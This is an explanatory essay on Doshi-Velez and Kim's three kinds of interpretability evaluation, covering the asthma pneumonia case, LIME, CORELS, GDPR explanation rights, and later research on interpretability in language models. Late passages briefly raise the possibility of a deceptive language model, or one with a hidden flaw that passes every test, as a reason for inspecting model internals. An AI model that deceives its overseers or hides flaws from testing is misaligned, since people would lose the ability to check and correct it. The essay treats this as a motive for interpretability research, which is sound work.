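# Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of interpretability evaluation, and how later research measures up to them

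## Interpretable machine learning before 2017 and how it was tested

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Such a system learns a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote, and nobody can simply read the rules that the most accurate systems learn. By early 2017 the field was large (a Google Scholar search turned up more than 20,000 related publications from the previous five years), but it had no agreed definition of interpretability and no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) tried to supply both. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain a model or present it in understandable terms to a human, and they sorted the ways of testing it into three kinds.

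Finale Doshi-Velez was then at Harvard University and Been Kim at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Doshi-Velez had built an interpretable model that groups medical diagnoses using a disease hierarchy, and Kim had built one that explains each cluster of data by a typical example.

### Models people can read and models they cannot

A trained model is a function, produced by a learning process, that takes an input and returns a prediction. For instance, it might take 46 facts about a patient and return a probability of death. The model is a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other, as with a neural network whose prediction depends on thousands of numerical weights.

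Other models are simple enough to read directly. A rule list is a chain of conditions, such as "if it is sunny and hot, swim; otherwise, if it is snowing, ski; otherwise, work." A short decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question, such as whether a patient is over 65 and, if so, whether their blood pressure is low. A sparse linear model adds up only a few weighted facts, such as two points for age and one for a fast pulse.

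People can also leave a black-box model unchanged and explain its behaviour after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of explaining that a tumour was classified as malignant because the model treats it as similar to certain other tumours. Feature attribution, a common kind of post-hoc explanation, scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

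### The asthma rule

Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial for the machine-learning conference ICML, opened with a medical case that the field retells often. The fullest account comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s a large project in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor; guessing gives 0.5.)

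A less accurate but readable model, which learned explicit rules, produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that lowered their risk.

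Testing accuracy on held-out data did not reveal this. Held-out data are examples that researchers keep out of training so they can test the model on new cases. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed had 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. The test patients came from the same records, and their doctors had treated asthma just as aggressively. The asthma pattern therefore held among them too, and a model that relied on it scored better. The test measured how well a model predicts death under the care patients had received, but the project needed to know who could safely do without that care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) points out that the same model could suit an insurer, who only wants to forecast deaths under existing care.

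The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. It knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatics, but it worried about the patterns it had not found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive care, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could see the pattern's weight in that model and change it.

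Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on the pneumonia data. The model adds up separate risk curves, one for each fact about the patient. It reached an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression, so readability did not reduce accuracy on this problem. The curves showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain or heart disease.

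The case is good evidence that a high score on held-out data can hide a dangerous pattern, but the readable model used at the time hid some of the dangerous patterns too. Nobody looked inside the neural network to confirm that it had learned the asthma rule, though Caruana infers that it must have. Nobody ran an experiment on whether doctors catch more such errors with a readable model than without one. The case shows why someone might want an explanation, but not how to find out whether a given explanation is any good.

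### "You'll know it when you see it"

Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers usually evaluated interpretability in one of two ways. Some used their system in an application, or a simplified version of one, and inferred from its usefulness that it must be somehow interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, typically rule lists or sparse linear models, and then presented an algorithm that finds the most accurate model in that class. The second approach doesn't require anyone to examine the resulting model, because researchers have already assumed that its class is interpretable.

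Both habits, in their view, rest largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some value in this notion, because a short rule list looks understandable to people, and people are the right judges. The claim that such a model is interpretable therefore has face validity, meaning that it looks true on its face. But face validity is not enough to determine whether every model in an approved class is equally interpretable, whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that uses few typical examples, or whether a doctor at a bedside and a scientist with a month to spare need the same kind of interpretability.

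The ICML tutorial illustrated the point about model classes with an exercise in which the audience followed decision trees for a given input and clapped, stomped or raised a hand according to the answer. The first full example had three questions. A later one had about twenty, and the presenters then asked about the system's overall logic and which feature mattered most. Both were decision trees, so a paper that treated that whole model class as interpretable could have called either one interpretable.

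### Two earlier tests with people

Researchers had run controlled tests with people before 2017, including two well-known ones. One tested topic models, programs that sort a large collection of documents into themes. Each theme, or topic, is a list of words with probabilities, and users usually guess what it is about from the few most probable words. Researchers scored these models by held-out likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the words in documents it has not seen, and mostly assumed that the topics made sense.

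Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested the assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) with a task they called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words from a randomly chosen topic and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that its rarity would not give it away. Then they shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong. Among *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig* and *cow*, most people spot *apple* at once. If a topic's words have no clear connection, people can only guess. The score, called model precision, is the share of people who pick the intruder.

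The study tested three types of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The judges were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Eight workers did each job, at 7 to 15 cents a job. One model had placed *taxis* in a topic with words like *committee*, *legislation* and *republican*, but seven of the eight workers chose it as the intruder.

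Models with better likelihood scores tended to have lower precision. The correlated topic model, which predicted unseen text best in most of the comparisons, produced the topics that people found least coherent. A second task, in which people had to spot the topic that did not belong to a document, gave similar results. The test itself may explain part of this mismatch. The correlated model is designed to learn topics that resemble each other, so an intruder from a neighbouring topic may fit in too well, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the likelihood score that the field had used to rank its models did not measure whether people could make sense of them. Word intrusion is also limited, because it tests whether a list of words is coherent but not whether the list helps anyone find an article.

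The other test came with LIME, a method of feature attribution that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. To explain why a classifier labelled a text as it did, LIME makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a sparse linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Formally, the explanation of an input *x* is

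ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where *f* is the black box, *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models, *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x* (with πₓ as the measure of nearness), and Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ω simply forbids more than a set number of words. A check without people came first: on models simple enough for the experimenters to know which features mattered, LIME recovered over 90% of them. This is a test of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, whether or not anybody understands it.

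The experiments with people began with two classifiers that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first had learned from accidental patterns in the data. For example, the word "Posting", part of the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the second classifier after removing many such words by hand, and they collected 819 web pages for each class to test both classifiers on other material.

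| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Mechanical Turk workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from two classifiers and said which would do better in the real world. The worse classifier had the higher held-out accuracy. Workers saw at most six documents, with six words in each explanation. The experiment had four versions with 100 people in each, two using LIME and two using a simpler method. For each method, one version used randomly chosen documents and the other used documents selected for variety. Workers did well in all four versions, and best with LIME and the varied documents. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the explanations, because it had no group that saw only the documents and the predictions.

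In a second experiment, workers crossed out words they thought the original classifier should not use. Ten people worked on the original classifier, five more worked on each resulting classifier, and another five worked on each of those, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and each path through the three rounds took about eleven minutes of work.

In the third and best-remembered experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, and asked whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked. After the students saw the same pictures with the regions behind each prediction highlighted, the number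 who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The drop in trust is large, but the group was small. There was also no control group, so some students may have grown suspicious just from being asked the same questions twice. The experimenters had also planted a single flaw that was easy to see once the snow was highlighted, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would spot a flaw that nobody planted.

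### One word for several things

Even a well-run experiment needs a clear definition of what it tests, and Lipton argued in 2016 that the field had none. Papers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on the meaning but nobody had written it down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the latter.

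Lipton found that researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons: to justify trust, to find causes, to know whether a model would carry over to new conditions, to give a decision-maker more information, and to check for fairness. The properties they thought made a model interpretable varied just as much. Some meant transparency, an understanding of how the model works, which took several forms. A person might be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time (which Lipton calls simulatability), each input and weight might have a plain meaning of its own (decomposability), or the training procedure might come with guarantees, such as always arriving at the same solution. Other researchers meant post-hoc explanation, which need not reveal how the model works.

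Something can be interpretable in one of these senses and not the other. People can explain their decisions, which makes them interpretable in the post-hoc sense, but nobody can trace the computation in a brain. A linear model with thousands of hand-crafted inputs can be harder to work through than a compact neural network, so the common assumption that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not does not always hold. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or a weak immune system.

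Lipton was even more wary of post-hoc explanations that developers tune to please their audience, because these may be plausible but false. He compared this to admissions officers crediting "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that actually track race. He argued that anyone making a claim about interpretability should first define the term and then, for post-hoc methods, give evidence that the explanation achieves its stated purpose. He did not work out what that evidence should look like, which is roughly the question Doshi-Velez and Kim took up.

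### The expected legal deadline

Doshi-Velez and Kim also saw urgency in a legal deadline. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), was to replace the older data protection directive on 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person generally has a right to human intervention and to contest the outcome. Other articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, concluded that the law would in effect create a right to an explanation, with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever was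 greater. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how the inputs relate to the prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim treated the requirement for an explanation as settled.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) argued that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation. The question remained in dispute until *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a case about a customer in Austria who failed an automated credit check for a phone contract of 10 euros a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which data it used and how, and handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that one suitable form is to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.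 The legal standard therefore depends on what the affected person can understand. Lipton had already asked in 2016 how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

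## The 2017 argument that explanations are needed when a problem is incompletely specified

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted machine-learning systems to explain their decisions even where no law gives companies a reason to provide explanations. People give these systems goals that nobody can fully write down, and a system can go wrong in the part that is missing. They argued that an explanation gives a person a chance to notice the error.

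### The definition and the argument

Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted their definition of interpretability from Merriam-Webster's entry for "interpret", adding that the terms must be understandable "to a human". The definition covers both a model that people can read directly and a post-hoc explanation of a black box.

The 2017 argument leaves open what an explanation is. Some philosophers treat an explanation as a logical proof, others as an account of a mechanism. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo called explanations the currency in which people exchange beliefs, and noted that researchers were only beginning to ask what makes some explanations better than others. Another psychologist, Frank Keil, took a broader view that includes understanding people do not put into words. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed to work out a definition from data rather than choose between these accounts.

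The idea they relied on most came from a 2004 chapter by Keil and two colleagues, who wrote that "explanations may highlight an incompleteness". The argument they built on it has three steps:

1. People want systems to be safe, fair and so on, but nobody can write all of these goals down completely.
2. Developers can train a system only towards a goal that someone has written down, and can test it only against a criterion that someone has written down. Whatever is missing escapes both.
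3. If the system can explain its reasoning, a person can judge whether that reasoning is sound in light of the unwritten goals, and so see the effects of the gap.

The psychology supports the last step only by analogy. Keil's chapter is about how well people judge their own understanding. For example, someone who tries to explain how a lock works may discover that they don't know. In the 2017 argument, however, a machine gives the explanation, and the person reading it has to find what the designers left out.

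The argument also doesn't apply to every goal. Researchers had already formally defined privacy and some kinds of fairness, and Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that rigorous work on both had flourished without interpretability.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty, which people can quantify. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's location that combines several measurements. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that one radar puts the missile 100 km away with a standard error of 3 km, and another puts it 105 km away with a standard error of 4 km. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate gives each reading a weight of one over its squared error:

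(100/9 + 105/16) ÷ (1/9 + 1/16) = 101.8 km

The standard error of this estimate is 1/√(1/9 + 1/16) = 2.4 km. The missile is therefore probably between 97 and 107 km away, and a third radar would narrow the range.

By contrast, another of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep taking the drug. Suppose drug A lowers cholesterol by 40% in people who take it and drug B by 30%, with each figure accurate to within 2 percentage points. The system recommends A, and the margin of error is too small to cast doubt on that choice. But A has unpleasant side effects, so half of its patients stop taking it, compared with a fifth of B's. The average reduction across all patients is then 0.5 × 40 = 20% for A and 0.8 × 30 = 24% for B, so B is the better choice. A larger trial of the same kind would reduce the margin of error, but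 the system would still recommend A.

Once somebody thinks of side effects, researchers can measure how many patients stop treatment, and the problem becomes one of ordinary uncertainty. The hard part is thinking of them. A doctor might do so after reading that the system chose A purely for its effect on cholesterol.

### Five scenarios

Doshi-Velez and Kim described five situations in which a problem is incomplete, one of which is scientific understanding. A scientist wants knowledge, but nobody can completely state what knowledge is, so the scientist can at best ask for explanations and turn them into knowledge. The explanation is itself the goal here, rather than a check on something else. Not everyone agrees that science needs such explanations. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical debate, describe the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument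 that scientists can learn about melanoma from a network they understand poorly. On this view, a lack of evidence about how the model relates to the disease limits what they can learn.

Safety is incompletely specified because nobody can test a system such as a self-driving car in every situation it will meet, or identify every undesirable output in advance.

A bank might want its loan approval system to meet an ethical goal such as fairness, but its notion of fairness may be too abstract to turn into code. Any protections it does encode will cover only the biases that somebody has thought of. For example, word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text, picked up a gender bias that nobody intended and that people noticed only afterwards.

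The cholesterol system is an example of mismatched objectives, because it optimizes a proxy for the real goal. Objectives are also mismatched when an engineer has a model that predicts engine failures but wants to learn from the data how to build a better car.

The remaining scenario, a trade-off between goals, fits the argument less well. Privacy and accuracy may each have an exact definition, but engineers may not know how much improving one reduces the other. They can often find out without an explanation, by training the system at several levels of privacy and measuring its accuracy at each. Someone must still decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy, and an explanation of the model does not settle that.

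### When nobody needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that an explanation is unnecessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust its decisions, even if it is imperfect. Their examples were ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

Postal code sorting clearly does not need explanations. A misread digit usually just delays a letter, and the post office can count the errors because every envelope has a correct answer.

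Collision avoidance probably qualifies, but only under the second condition, since a failure may kill hundreds of people. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) noted that the airline industry has safety guidelines and tests, although these sometimes turn out to be incomplete. But they also say, in their account of safety, that nobody can test a complex system completely. If collision avoidance still needs no explanation, then enough testing and experience can make up for an incomplete specification.

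Ad servers are the weakest example. An irrelevant ad does the viewer little harm, but a server that showed well-paid jobs mainly to men would do a lot. The 2017 paper cites research on protecting privacy in targeted advertising, and in 2021 Doshi-Velez and Kim listed advertising among the areas too new for any public consensus on what to allow. By that description, advertising is an incompletely specified problem.

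Within weeks of the paper's appearance, the statistician Roger Peng raised a more general difficulty in *When do we need interpretability?* (Peng, 2017). He agreed that nobody needs to know how Netflix picks a film as long as the viewer likes it, whereas a study of air pollution and lung cancer may need a more interpretable model. But he expected this distinction to fade. He wrote that a lack of interpretability is fine "until it's not", because people need to know what to adjust when something goes wrong. A system can therefore quickly go from needing no explanation to needing one, and its owners may not see the change coming.

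This is a good objection to treating the exemptions as permanent, though it doesn't show that every repair needs an explanation. A post office whose sorter starts misreading a new typeface can retrain it on examples and count the errors again. Peng also predicted that interpretability would follow the same path as reproducible research, which scientists once thought necessary only for some studies but later expected of nearly all. The comparison is weak in one respect, because other scientists can check whether an analysis is reproducible by rerunning it, but in 2017 there was no agreed way to check whether a model was interpretable.

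### Whether explanations reveal the gaps

Training and testing against written criteria will almost certainly miss whatever nobody wrote down, so people need some other way to find it. It does not follow that they need explanations, and Doshi-Velez and Kim were careful to call explanations only one of the ways to make the effects of such gaps visible.

Their 2021 article describes several others. A company can disclose how it collected its data, so that people who learn a face detector was trained largely on pale faces can question how well it works on darker ones. A regulator can monitor a system's errors after its release. Designers can also guarantee some properties in advance, for example that a higher income will never lower a person's credit score if everything else stays the same.

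An explanation reveals a gap only if the gap shows up in it and the reader knows enough to recognise it. Both conditions were met in the pneumonia project, where the doctors could read the strange rule about asthma and knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. The cholesterol case is harder because side effects play no part in the system's reasoning, so the doctor has to notice that they are missing. The 2017 argument gives no reason to think that readers will usually manage this, and only experiments can show how often they do.

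### Krishnan's objection: pursue the aims directly

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) questioned whether there is a black box problem at all. Krishnan argued that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical property captures it. It is also unclear whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the inner workings, or the reasons that would justify the prediction. These can differ, especially in neural networks. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with asking a person why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons are firing.

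Krishnan's other argument, which bears more directly on the case for explanations, is that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and can often pursue that aim without interpreting the algorithm. A bank worried about discrimination can compare approval rates and error rates across groups of applicants. Krishnan thinks that people who focus on interpretability overlook such options because they treat one possible solution as the problem. *Trust in AI* (2022) takes a stronger position on trust, another of the aims on the 2017 list. It argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interaction with the black box is both.

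Krishnan hardly disagrees with Doshi-Velez and Kim about aims that people can state precisely, since Doshi-Velez and Kim had already said that work on privacy and fairness could proceed without interpretability. They disagree about aims that nobody can state precisely, and Kim and Doshi-Velez give the best reply on these. Anyone who monitors a system has to decide in advance what to record. A bank that tracks race, gender and age will not find out that its system serves some other group badly. Inspecting the model can expose flaws that nobody was looking for, which Kim and Doshi-Velez call "unknown unknowns".

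Beisbart and Räz also find Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They suggest that interpretability might be valuable in itself, or useful for many purposes, as money is. The comparison with money fits the argument from incompleteness well, because people save money partly for needs they cannot foresee.

The reply works only if inspection turns up unexpected flaws often enough to be worth the effort. If it rarely does, Krishnan's advice is better even for vague aims, and people would do more good by refining the aims and measuring more things. Krishnan did not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

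### Rudin's objection: use a readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that people need to see how a system reaches important decisions, but denies that post-hoc explanations show them this. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be an equivalent model that people could read, so nobody would need the black box. If the explanation matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

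An explanation can predict a black box's outputs well and still misdescribe how the black box arrives at them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

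Her alternative is to train a readable model from the start. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the rule list *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*)

where λ sets the price of each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. LIME, the attribution method described earlier, fits its simple model to the outputs of a black box. CORELS fits its simple model to the data, so there is no black box for it to misrepresent.

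CORELS produced three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using so many factors also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance that all 130 are right is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%.

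The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says people could probably understand it if its owner published it. Her broader evidence is that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions much more. She proposed that the law might forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

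Later research has supported her distrust of post-hoc methods. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), despite its title, lists many studies that found them unreliable, including one proving that popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves.

The best reply is that an inaccurate explanation can still help people find gaps. Someone certifying a system needs to know that its explanation is correct, but a hint is enough for someone looking for problems, because they can check it against the model itself. Rudin comes close to conceding this when she discusses a network that read the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's health. She writes that a readable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem. But a misleading explanation can also lead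 people to pursue a problem that doesn't exist, as she thinks happened with COMPAS, or reassure them when they should be worried.

A readable model may also be unavailable. Kim and Doshi-Velez say such models are arguably the moral gold standard for high-stakes decisions, but note that neural networks were far ahead in computer vision and that a company may be unable to abandon a system it already has.

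Readable models had also seemed out of reach for language. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested Rudin's idea there in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its internal activity through a layer of concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, just before it produces a word. The score of each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from a remainder that the concepts do not capture. The loss in performance was small and did not grow as the models became larger. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

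This is strong evidence against the assumption that readability must require greater and greater sacrifices as models grow. Still, Steerling-8B is not readable in the way that three rules are. A person can see which concepts contributed to a word, but an ordinary neural network works out which concepts are present. The concepts' names may also mislead. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a forum post, points out that labelling part of a model "tree" doesn't make it easier to check that the part reliably represents trees. This objection hardly applies to Rudin's rule list, whose inputs are recorded facts such as age, but it matters for concepts a model must learn to recognise.

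### Language models whose uses nobody can list

A postal sorter has one job, but people use a general-purpose language model for tasks that its developers never considered, so the model's specification is incomplete from the start. Thorough validation cannot exempt the model as a whole from the need for explanations, because people can validate only the uses they have thought of.

Even the goals that developers write down are hard to test from outside. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, identified 56 safety claims in the published documentation of two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They judged that 29 of the claims could be tested by prompting the models, and a standard benchmark covered only 17 of those 29. Most of the claims that prompting could not test concern internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider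 cannot repeat. Developers could check some of these without explanations, so the count is better evidence that testing leaves gaps than that explanations fill them.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for that conclusion in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They think interpretability could be especially useful when people have only a vague idea of what to test for, or none at all. Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine form for "doctor". The translation is valid, so it passes an accuracy test. But if the model chose the masculine form because of the profession, it has a bias that could affect many other sentences. Someone who understood the model's internal workings might discover this bias before anyone thought to test for it.

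They also show how such a discovery could be mistaken. If every doctor in the examples is a man and every man is a doctor, a component that responds to "doctor" looks exactly like one that responds to "male", but only the first would be evidence of bias. Lee and colleagues therefore want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour in new conditions. None of the four families of methods they assessed meets all three standards. Concept bottlenecks, which include Steerling-8B, did well on falsifiability but failed on prediction.

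Doshi-Velez and Kim called explanations one of several ways to deal with an incompletely specified problem. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about alignment, the task of making AI systems behave as people intend. Alignment concerns what a model is really optimising for, and they argue that nobody can fully establish this without interpretability. They give a good reason to doubt that outside testing is enough, since a model with a hidden flaw may pass every test, but this doesn't show that current interpretability methods can find the flaw. They also observe that alignment still relies on further training and careful data selection, and that many people see little practical impact from interpretability research.

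Been Kim also returned to the subject in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a language model should explain itself in conversation and adapt to what the user already knows. Kim and her colleagues value the resulting human understanding for its own sake, which is one of the possibilities that Beisbart and Räz raised against Krishnan. But they accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour, particularly if the model is deceptive, and recommend examining a model's internals when safety is at stake.

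That recommendation runs into the problem of incompleteness again. Researchers derive an explanation of a language model from some set of inputs, and they can't check that it holds for all the model's uses if nobody can list those uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, report that findings about language models often fail to carry over to new conditions. Tan and Liu (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, ask whether the difficulty of explaining such large models is temporary or inherent.

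The most direct test so far, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), used 270 much simpler models trained to classify strings of brackets. Several rules would fit the training examples, and the researchers looked for internal structures that would indicate which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar strings. Models with one such structure usually followed the rule the researchers expected. An explanation can therefore help predict a model's behavior on untested cases, at least when the task is as narrow as matching brackets.

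## The three kinds of evaluation and the plan to connect them

Only experiments can show whether explanations help people notice what a specification leaves out, and much of the 2017 paper is about which experiments to run. Doshi-Velez and Kim first posted it as *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* and soon retitled it. They started from the existing convention in machine learning that a test should fit the contribution. Researchers who build a game-playing program show that it can beat a strong human player, and those who propose a general learning method try it on many standard datasets. For interpretability, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three kinds of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and what they do.

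| Kind of evaluation | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, usually experts | The real task, or a close part of it |
| Human-grounded | People, often laypeople | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Nothing; researchers compute a formal measure |

### Experts on real tasks

In application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use an explanation do their own work with it. If researchers claim that a system helps doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose patients with its help, and the researchers measure how well they do at that task, such as how many errors they catch or whether their decisions discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim borrowed this standard from research on human-computer interaction. In one of their examples, a system gives students hints on their homework, and researchers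 would judge it by the students' scores on a later test.

Experts are busy and expensive, so a simpler or partial version of the task is also acceptable, as long as experts still do it. More experts are willing to take part if the session is shorter.

For both versions, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended comparing the system's explanations with explanations written by people. For example, a doctor might work with the system's output in some cases and with a colleague's note in others. This demanding baseline gives an idea of how much a good explanation could achieve. To learn whether the system's explanation helps at all, researchers also need a group that sees the predictions without any explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not ask for such a group in their 2017 paper, and the LIME experiments lacked one.

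Success in such a trial is strong evidence because the trial tests the system on the task it was built for, but the evidence is narrow. A bank can't learn which explanations its loan officers need from a result about doctors and pneumonia.

### Laypeople on simplified tasks

Human-grounded evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one so that experiments can be cheaper and larger. Laypeople can usually take part, so researchers don't have to pay specialists. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it best suited to general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have very little time. In an abstract task, researchers can hold the difficulty constant and vary only the explanation, which would be very hard to do in an emergency ward.

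A simplified task has no patients to diagnose, so researchers need another way to judge the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed three experiments:

- **Binary forced choice.** People see two explanations and choose the better one.
- **Forward simulation.** People see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model would output, even if the model is wrong.
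- **Counterfactual simulation.** People see an explanation, an input and an output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

Forced choice quantifies face validity, but it only records people's opinions, while the two simulation tasks have right answers. People may prefer an explanation that doesn't let them predict anything. Doshi-Velez and Kim also counted the word-intrusion test for topic models as a form of forward simulation, although people in that test pick out the word that doesn't belong instead of predicting an output from an input.

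### Scores without people

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers test explanations without people. They choose a formal measure to stand in for an explanation's quality, such as the number of rules in a list or the number of features in a linear model. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these tests "proxy tasks". They are attractive because even a simple study with people takes time and money and usually needs approval from an ethics board.

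Once researchers have a formula, finding a good model becomes an optimisation problem, though often a hard one. The number of rules, for example, is a whole number, so an algorithm can't improve it through small adjustments as it would the weights of a neural network. The CORELS algorithm solves a problem of this type, in which each extra rule adds a penalty λ.

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once a class of models, or a penalty on complexity, had passed a test such as a human-grounded experiment. In one of their examples, researchers show that they have made a model more accurate, after someone has already shown that people can interpret models of that class. In the other, researchers show that their method gives sparser models than its rivals, after someone has already shown that sparsity is the right thing to measure. Without that earlier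 work, a functionally-grounded score still relies on the old habit of simply declaring a class of models interpretable.

They allowed two exceptions, for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Both are sensible, because nobody should pay for a large trial of an algorithm that barely works or test a doubtful explanation on patients in danger. But they set no limit on how long a method may count as immature, so almost anyone with a new method can claim the first exception.

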